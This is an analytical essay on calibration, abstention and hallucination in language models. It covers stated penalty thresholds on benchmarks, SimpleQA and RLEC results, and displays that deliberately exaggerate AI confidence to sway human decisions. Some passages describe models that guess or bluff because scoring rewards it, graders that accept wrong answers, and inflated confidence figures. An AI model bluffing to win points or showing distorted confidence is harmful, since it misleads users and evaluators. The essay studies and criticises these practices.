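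Recalibration cannot add information about which cases are doubtful. If the more accurate model's confidence scores are worse at identifying its errors, the operator has to weigh better labels against a less useful review queue. The better choice depends on how many cases staff can review.

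## Stated penalties for wrong answers: the open-rubric proposal

The operator of a review queue can set a confidence threshold because it knows how much effort a review takes and how much harm an uncaught error does. A language model that answers a question directly has to choose between answering and saying "I don't know", usually with no information about how serious a mistake would be. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose supplying this information in tests by stating each question's scoring rule, including the penalty for a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, calls this an "open rubric". Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, also deduct points for wrong answers and say so in their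 instructions.

The proposal rests on an explanation of why models make things up. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model first learns to imitate text and its text probabilities are calibrated, its error rate on facts will be at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such facts, but developers choose between models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it fewer points than an answer with factual errors.

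### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)L=(1+L)\,p-L.$$

This is above zero only if $p$ exceeds $t=L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold $t$, the benchmark therefore sets the penalty at $L=t/(1-t)$. The Nature paper uses four thresholds. The last column shows what an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns at each:

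| Threshold $t$ | Penalty $L$ | Average score of a 60% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At $L=3$, for example, the average is $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$, so the model should abstain and take the zero. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

A benchmark can also give credit for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention $t$. If $t$ is 0.75, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, while abstaining earns 0.75. The best choice on each question is the same as with the penalty. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiment because they found it easier to understand.

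### Behavioral calibration and how to audit it

Kalai and colleagues say a model has behavioral calibration if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. The model never has to state a probability. An auditor can test for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the numbers of right answers, errors and abstentions.

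A model can no longer do well by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence, because each of them costs points.

The simplest check is whether at least a share $t$ of the given answers are right, but a model can pass it while answering many questions it should decline. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 700 questions and a 50% chance on each of another 300. With a threshold of 0.75, it should decline the 300. If it answers everything, it will get about 815 of the 1,000 questions right and pass, but its expected average score will be 0.26, compared with 0.56 if it declines the harder questions.

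*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition. The share of declined questions that the model could have answered correctly must be below $t$. This condition detects excessive caution, but a model that never abstains also satisfies it.

Comparing neighboring thresholds works better. If a model answers a question at a threshold of 0.5 but declines it at 0.75, its behavior implies a 50% to 75% chance of being right, so that share of such answers should be correct. The thresholds are then bin edges, with the usual drawbacks of binning, and three thresholds above zero give only four bins. Models also vary from run to run, so some questions will change bins by chance.

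Behavioral calibration also needs a companion requirement. A model that is right 60% of the time but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones could answer every question at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.75. Its behavioral calibration would be perfect, but its choices would be no more informative than the courier's "64%" on every parcel. The average score reflects this, since the model earns only 0.2 at the first threshold and 0 at the second.

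### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule changes which systems look best by running four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared each model with a version that adds a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

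The table shows average scores. "Not stated" means that the model saw only the question, and the researchers applied the penalty afterwards.

| Model | Consistency check | Not stated, $L=0$ | Not stated, $L=1$ | Stated, $L=0$ | Stated, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
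| | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With a penalty of 0, the score is accuracy, so the difference between the first two number columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the scoring was stated, the version with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty.

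The result is a little less striking than it looks, because at $L=1$ the check also wins when the model does not know the scoring, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the ranking there. At $L=0$ with the scoring stated, the researchers replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, which unsurprisingly helps accuracy. Stating the scoring lets the same model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do. The effect is clearest in Grok 4, whose score at $L=1$ without any consistency check rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the question included the scoring.

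Stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. At $L=3$ and $L=9$, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative average score means that the share of right answers among those given was below the stated threshold $t$, which was 75% at $L=3$ and 90% at $L=9$.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows what an accuracy ranking hides. These are the results from the same researchers, as shares of all SimpleQA questions:

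| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 0.09 points per error, GPT-5-mini would score higher. When both are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. In the last two rows, telling GPT-5-mini to guess produced about 62 more answers per 100 questions, of which about 6 were right. It had therefore been declining questions it had roughly a 9% chance of getting right, which is sensible at any of the proposed penalties.

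### From thresholds to the Brier reward

Stated penalties and the calibration rewards used in training look like different ideas, but averaging the first gives the second. Suppose a model states a confidence $c$, and a program uses it to sit a whole series of exams, one for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The program submits the answer in every exam with a threshold below $c$ and abstains in the others. Now give the exam with threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$. These weights add up to 1. A right answer earns

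$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c-c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

This is exactly the RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty.

The honest report is also the best one. In each exam, answering raises the expected score of a model with a true chance $p$ if $t<p$ and lowers it if $t>p$. If the model states $c=p$, it answers in exactly the exams where answering raises its expected score.

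In the exam with threshold $t$, a right and a wrong answer differ by $1+L=1/(1-t)$ points, which becomes very large near $t=1$. The weight $2(1-t)$ cancels this growth, so the difference between right and wrong counts the same in every exam. Other non-negative weights give other safe rewards of the kind that Tan and colleagues describe, provided the integral for a right answer is finite. For example, weighting all exams equally gives their reward that punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The logarithmic score would need a weight of $1/t$, whose integral from zero is infinite. To use this score, Wu and colleagues leave out thresholds very close to 0 and 1.

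Choosing a calibration reward therefore means deciding how much weight to give each level of caution. A developer who expects most users to need 90% reliability could give that level more weight.

### Training on stated thresholds

Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance, first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems, with a random threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty for wrong answers. This direct approach failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at $t=0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

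They then trained the model to state a confidence, using the averaged reward, and had a program compare that confidence with the threshold, which worked better. Their main measure is the logarithm of the improvement in the ratio of right to wrong answers, across all thresholds, compared with answering every question. On BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, the small model reached 0.806 and GPT-5 reached 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio improved by a factor of 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But each model is compared only with itself, so one model can score higher than another while solving far fewer problems. The small model had also trained on mathematics with this kind of reward.

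In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier failure to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which also causes overconfidence when outcomes are random. If half of the responses in a group are wrong and the other half abstain, the rewards are −1 and 0 at $t=0.5$, and −9 and 0 at $t=0.9$. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both cases become −1 and +1, so the larger penalty is lost. The threshold still affects the normalized rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

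Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division, so penalties near $t=1$ are large enough to dominate training. To counter this, RLEC multiplies all rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and raises $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. This scaling does not change the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile. RLEC draws most thresholds evenly between 0 and 0.9, so by the end of training the weighting across that range is the one that produces the Brier reward.

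On eight benchmarks, as the threshold $t$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Results for models trained with the earlier method, or with a fixed penalty of 1, barely changed.

The averages imply roughly the following per 100 questions:

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
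|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 10 | 49 |

So the stricter instruction avoided about 16 errors and lost about 14 right answers. It gives users real control, but the model's 81% accuracy was still well short of the 90% target. At a penalty of 9, the model would score about −0.5 per question, worse than if it had answered nothing. A user who writes "90%" into the prompt can expect more caution, but not necessarily 90% accuracy.

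Other methods reward abstention without a stated threshold. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for models that answer from retrieved documents, combines a Brier penalty on answers with a reward for abstaining. That reward depends on how many of the model's other attempts at the same question were right.

### Do models act on an internal confidence?

A model could learn to abstain on questions that look hard, such as those with obscure names, without using an estimate of its chance of being right. This would matter for an audit because such a rule might fail on new kinds of question.

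Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use their confidence to decide when to abstain in a Google DeepMind study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice, required four models to answer, and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

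To test whether confidence causes abstention or only predicts it, they also intervened on the model. In Gemma 3 27B, they compared the internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and added the difference to the model's activity while it answered. Pushing towards high confidence reduced abstentions, and pushing towards low confidence increased them. In a last experiment, they varied a threshold stated in the prompt, and the models used their confidence to apply it.

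This is good evidence that the signal exists and affects behavior. However, the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the direction they added may encode "do not abstain" as well as "this answer is right". The prompt in the last experiment also told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with the threshold, which is more help than a one-line scoring rule gives. Together with the negative scores on SimpleQA, the findings suggest that models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but that their confidence is too high or the threshold they apply is too low.

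### Benchmarks that penalize errors

Tests that count errors separately already exist. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. That corresponds to a 50% threshold, but the threshold does not appear in the question.

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a hallucination rate. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two days after the Nature paper, had a record accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to the blog Live in the Future. Since the model answered 57% of the questions correctly, the 86% must be a share of the remaining 43%. The model was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would score an average of 0.20 per question. With a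 penalty of 3, it would score −0.54, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never answering.

Leading models look better on a biology benchmark that asks about 200 invented species names. According to the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Score Calculation*, a refusal earns the full three points. Of 57 models, the best gave seriously false descriptions for at most 0.5% of the names and the weakest for about 65%. But refusing is always correct on this test, so a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score. The benchmark needs a matching set of real species to detect excessive caution.

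OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that more tests of this kind will not change much while the main leaderboards still reward lucky guesses. It therefore proposes adding stated penalties to benchmarks developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench for programming. This seems right about incentives, but scores with penalties can't be compared with a benchmark's past results, so the $L=0$ version would have to stay in use for that comparison.

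### Who sets the threshold, and what abstaining costs

One objection is that nobody knows the right penalty, because the harm from a wrong answer varies. Expanding an acronym incorrectly does little harm, while giving the wrong load limit for an elevator could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues reply that even an arbitrary threshold makes grading fair as long as the question states it, and that one model can be best at every stated threshold. If the penalty is unstated, a model that often abstains scores best under some values and one that rarely abstains scores best under others.

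The reply works for a single threshold, but a leaderboard usually wants one number. Take a bold model that always gets 60% right and 40% wrong, and a cautious one that gets 20% right and 10% wrong and abstains on the rest, whatever the threshold. Averaged over the four thresholds, the results are:

| Scoring | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Credit for abstaining | 0.60 | 0.58 |

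The two versions reward the same choice on every question, but they rank the models differently because the exam with a penalty of 9 outweighs the rest in the first version. Benchmark reports should therefore include the score at each threshold, or at least the weight given to each.

Frequent abstention has a cost of its own. At $t=0.9$, the RLEC model declined half the questions, and a person with no other source gets nothing from "I don't know". The scoring can allow for this. If an abstention costs $a$ points instead of 0, answering pays above

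$$\frac{L-a}{1+L}.$$

With $L=3$ and $a=1$, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Someone who loses a lot by getting no answer can simply state a lower $t$, while someone who can search the web or ask a colleague should state a higher one.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without stated scoring have the advantage of being closer to everyday use, where people rarely state a threshold. A model might learn to be careful only when a penalty is stated. A company can put a threshold in the standing instructions that its chatbot receives with every message, but the company would have to test whether the model follows that threshold on ordinary questions.

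Grading is another weak point, because language models often grade the answers and sometimes accept wrong ones, especially if they are long. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a model with a 73% chance of being right raises its expected score by answering when the stated threshold is 75%. The benchmark then rewards some of the bluffing it is supposed to discourage.

The three categories of right, wrong and abstain are also crude. A useful reply to a question about someone's birthday might be "sometime in autumn", and a biography can contain forty correct facts and one false one. Wu and colleagues trained a version that gives the whole answer and highlights the claims it is unsure of. This keeps useful content that a strict threshold would suppress, but the reader has to decide what to do with the highlighted claims.

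## Confidence shown to people who decide

A doctor or loan officer who sees a confidence figure has to decide what to do with it, as does a reader who sees doubtful claims highlighted. Calibrated figures are right on average, but people may still decide badly with them because they have their own opinions, misjudge probabilities, or find checking too much work. Some researchers have therefore deliberately shown people figures that differ from the calibrated ones.

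### What accepting advice is worth

In 2021, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts a system's answer or ignores it and solves the task alone. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs $\beta$. Solving the task costs an extra $\lambda$ in effort, and the person then gets it right with probability $a$. Accepting pays if the system's confidence is at least

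$$c = a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

In their main case, the person never makes a mistake ($a=1$), $\beta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Accepting earns 1 or −1, solving always earns 0.5, and the threshold is 75%. Two invented models, both perfectly calibrated, show what follows for 100 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 100% confidence | 50 | 56 |
| Remaining cases | 50 at 74% | 44 at 50% |
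| Right answers without a person | 87 | 78 |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.110 |
| Total payoff with a person | 50 + 25 = 75 | 56 + 22 = 78 |

Model A is more accurate and has the better Brier score, but Model B saves the person more work because Model A's advantage lies in cases that the person solves again anyway.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximize the expected payoff directly, using a formula to represent the person. On a synthetic dataset, a linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, while the average payoff from actual outcomes rose from 0.59 to 0.65. But this payoff fell on all four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths.

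Bansal and colleagues describe this as a known mismatch between training goals and evaluation measures. Their formula also has a more specific flaw, which is that it rewards exaggerated confidence, as the absolute difference does when used to score forecasts. When the person accepts an answer with confidence $h$, the formula gives $2h-1$ if the answer is right and $1-2h$ if it is wrong, instead of 1 and −1. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% scores 0.36 on average and stating 100% scores 0.60, although the person accepts the answer either way. The payoff example still holds, but it needs a better training method.

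### A person with their own opinion

Most people combine advice with their own judgment instead of choosing one or the other. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibrated advice can then make the best decisions practically undiscoverable. Their smallest example has six groups of equal size. With invented numbers, it could describe 600 patients whose doctor rates her own confidence that a treatment will help before she sees the system's figure. Each cell shows how many of 100 patients the treatment would help:

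| System's figure | Doctor's confidence low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 50% | no patients | 80 | 20 |
| 80% | no patients | no patients | 80 |

The system is calibrated. For example, the treatment would help 120 of the 300 patients for whom the system's confidence is 40%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since the treatment would help 20% of patients when her confidence is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high.

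Suppose each correct decision to treat or not to treat counts equally. The doctor alone or the system alone can get at most 360 of the 600 decisions right. The best rule that uses both confidences gets 480 right, but when the system's confidence is 50%, it treats patients if the doctor's confidence is medium and does not treat them if it is high. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational doctor who treats at one pair of confidences also treats when either is higher. The best rule that fits this assumption gets 420 right.

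More accurate predictions would not necessarily help. The problem can provably remain even if the system gives the exact probability based on all its data, because the doctor also sees things that are not in the data.

Their remedy is a condition called human alignment. Let $h$ be the person's confidence and $b$ the system's. The two are perfectly aligned if

$$P(y=1\mid h,b)\le P(y=1\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'.$$

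In words, the event never becomes less likely when neither confidence falls. In the table, at a figure of 50%, the rate drops from 80% to 20% when the doctor's confidence rises from medium to high, which is a violation of 60 percentage points. If violations are at most $\alpha$, apart from a small share of cases, some rational rule comes close to the best one. With one point for a right decision and none for a wrong one, that rule loses at most $2.5\alpha$, so violations of 2 percentage points lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

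Multicalibration achieves alignment if the subgroups are the person's own confidence levels. In the example, the doctor would enter her confidence first, and the system would then display 20% or 80%, whichever is right for that cell. A doctor who treats whenever the figure is above 50% then gets all 480 decisions right. The groups don't overlap, so ordinary histogram binning within each confidence level is enough. But the figure already includes the doctor's opinion, so if she adjusts it further because she feels sure, she counts her opinion twice.

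To look for the effect in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used 15,063 existing answers from 471 people in the US. The participants identified cities or art periods from pictures, detected sarcasm in online comments, or guessed from census data whether someone had a high income:

| Task | Largest violation of alignment | AUROC, advice alone | AUROC, person alone | AUROC, person with advice |
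|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Art | 0.06 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.22 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Census | 0.30 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

People with advice did better than the advice alone only on the best-aligned task. But they came within 0.001 of it on the worst-aligned task and fell furthest behind on the second-best-aligned one, so the link with alignment is weak. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked readers to treat the conclusions with caution until someone had run an experiment.

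### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. Each point won earned a bonus of £0.12.

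The AI was calibrated by design, because for each probability it stated, half the piles had slightly more red cards than stated and half had equally fewer. To vary alignment, the researchers biased which cards the players saw. About 100 people played in each of four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for the multicalibration:

| Group | Largest violation of alignment | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|
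| Unbiased cards | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Cards biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Cards biased towards the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Cards biased towards the AI's original figure, AI multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When their first guess was not the pile's majority color, players in the first two groups switched to that color at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the third. The third group therefore got the least help, although it had the lowest calibration error of the three.

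Alignment probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the third group, the cards pulled players towards the AI's figure, so when the cards misled a player, the AI's figure was often wrong in the same way and could not correct the mistake. The researchers also calculated that the best rational rule would have scored almost equally well in all groups, so the loss described by their theorem cannot account for a gap of 15 points.

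The fourth group had the same cards as the third and only the AI's figures changed, so comparing these two groups is cleaner. Multicalibration raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this increase was strong among players whose first guess was already the best one and weak among the rest.

Alignment might matter more to people who use a system for a long time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how much a person loses while learning when to trust the advice. With four levels of personal confidence and 100 possible values from the AI, a person has 400 combinations to learn about. Under perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of confidence. For $H$ personal levels, $B$ AI values and $T$ decisions, the total loss can grow at least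 as fast as $\sqrt{HBT}$ without alignment, but no faster than $\sqrt{HT\log T}$ with it, however many values the AI uses.

This theory assumes that the person always finds out what the right decision would have been. A trader can follow the price of a stock she did not buy, but a doctor who withholds a treatment may never learn whether it would have helped.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

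A perfectly aligned display still does not help people who give good advice too little weight. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to correct for this by changing the displayed confidence. They used the same four kinds of task, with 32 questions each:

1. Between 49 and 79 people per task answered on a sliding scale from one option to the other, saw the advice on the same scale, and could move their answer.
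2. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change the answer at all, which happened about half the time, and another to predict by how much.
3. They searched for the distortion of the advice that would give the best final answers according to these networks.
4. They recruited new participants and showed each of them either the original or the distorted advice, at random.

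The "AI" was in fact the average answer of earlier participants. Its ECE was 0.074, so it was roughly calibrated. If $A$ is the log-odds of the advice, the distorted figure is

$$g(A)=\sigma\bigl(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(a|A|+b)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The constant $a$ stretches the scale and $b$ sets a minimum confidence. With $a=b=1$, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and no advice appears with less than 73% confidence. The recommended answer never changes.

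Among participants in the US, the distorted advice improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. The researchers then tested the same distortion on 50 people per task in the UK. Compared with the original advice, the distorted advice raised final accuracy there by 8.5 percentage points on the art task and 1.7 points on the cities task. The gain was statistically significant for the US and UK data together ($p=0.009$).

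Participants also became more confident in the right answers, on a measure that counts confidence in wrong answers as negative. This result is weaker evidence because the measure rewards exaggeration, as does the formula for the expected payoff.

The accuracy gain is real but depends on the setting. Participants in the first round were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing advice, and the advice in the final tests was right 78% to 90% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. First-round participants were also told that the advice was right 80% of the time. If the final tests used the same instructions, they understated the accuracy of the advice for art (90%) and cities (87%), and the exaggeration partly made up for this. The same distortion would harm the decisions of an expert who is right more often than the system.

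### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, base their distortion on a general theory of perception instead of data from the task. They presented a short version at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky developed, people act as if a stated probability $p$ were

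$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.71$, an estimate for people in the US, a stated 10% feels like 17% and a stated 90% feels like 79%. The remedy is to adjust the displayed number so that it feels like the calibrated probability, which means showing about 5% when the probability is 10% and about 97% when it is 90%.

The experiment had two parts, each with 20 scenarios per participant. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. They received a small bonus or penalty depending on whether the borrower repaid. Everyone saw the outcome after each decision and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

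Different groups saw a neural network's raw output, that output after isotonic regression, or either of these with the prospect-theory correction. A control group saw figures like the corrected ones, but with random outcomes. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions. Isotonic regression with the correction gave a significantly higher correlation between predictions and actions than any other method, except in the loan task, where its lead over the corrected raw output was not significant.

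Reported trust did not differ significantly between the four systems with real outcomes, and it did not change significantly between the first scenario and the last. Nizri and colleagues suggest that people's actions may reveal trust better than a direct question does.

A higher correlation does not mean better decisions, however. The correction can raise the correlation by spreading out the displayed probabilities, even if people respond to each number as before. Suppose people's ratings equal the displayed probability plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the displayed probabilities also have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is 0.71. If the correction increases their standard deviation to 0.35, the correlation rises to 0.81. The control group does not rule this out, because its participants could see that the predictions were useless and had good reason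 to ignore them. Comparing the loan officers' bonuses between methods would have tested more directly whether the correction helped.

### Objections to distorted numbers

An auditor who sees only the display can't distinguish a deliberate distortion from a badly calibrated model. With the constants in the example above, advice shown at 80% is right 60% of the time, so the system fails any reasonable calibration target. An auditor who knows the constants can undo this distortion exactly, since it preserves order. The correction used by Nizri and colleagues can't always be undone exactly, because its approximate formula returns slightly more than 100% for calibrated probabilities from about 91% upwards. A display would have to cap these values, so 91% and 99% would look the same.

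The cap also shows how badly a distorted number can misinform someone. A loan officer who reads "100%" has no reason to expect that 9 of 100 such borrowers will default. Reusing the number adds to the harm. If a doctor repeats an inflated figure to a patient, the patient may weigh risks differently from the doctor and so need the true figure. A distortion designed for one decision can also worsen another that has a different threshold. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their system can mislead users, and they do not consider the method ready for practical use.

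Users may also adapt to exaggerated confidence. Participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the stated confidence was too high. At work, a person might notice that advice marked 80% is wrong four times in ten and start to discount every figure. The developer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. The steady trust ratings in the rain and loan tasks are only mildly reassuring, because 20 scenarios are too few for most people to detect the exaggeration.

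Adaptation could also affect people's own confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) notes that the self-confidence of people in a group converges and stays that way when they later decide alone. If an AI's displayed confidence has the same effect, a correction that uses the person's confidence would need regular refitting.

These objections outweigh the evidence for distortion so far. The participants in all these experiments were online volunteers paid small amounts, not professionals whose decisions affected others. Vodrahalli and colleagues compared the distorted advice only with the original advice. A display that gave the calibrated figure and added "people usually do better when they follow this advice" might achieve the same gain honestly. Multicalibration to the person's confidence is easier to defend because it changes the display but keeps it true.

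### A calibrated record beside an adjusted display

A developer who wants to adjust the displayed probability can at least keep the system auditable. For every case, the system would store the calibrated probability, the number displayed, the version of the rule linking them, the person's decision and the outcome. An auditor could then test the stored probabilities against the calibration target and check that the displayed numbers followed the declared rule. Banks do something similar when they estimate a probability of default and then add a margin of conservatism.

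The auditor should also test whether the adjustment improves decisions, which requires showing the plain calibrated figure in a random share of cases. An audit needs about 1,100 decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 75% to 80%. Detecting a gain of 2 points, like the one from multicalibration in the card game, takes about 7,100 with each display, and more if a few people make most of the decisions.

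A second record protects the auditor but not the person who reads the distorted number. The developer could tell users that the display is adjusted and show them the calibrated figure on request. Some users would then rely on that figure and lose any benefit of the adjustment, but they would know what the number meant.
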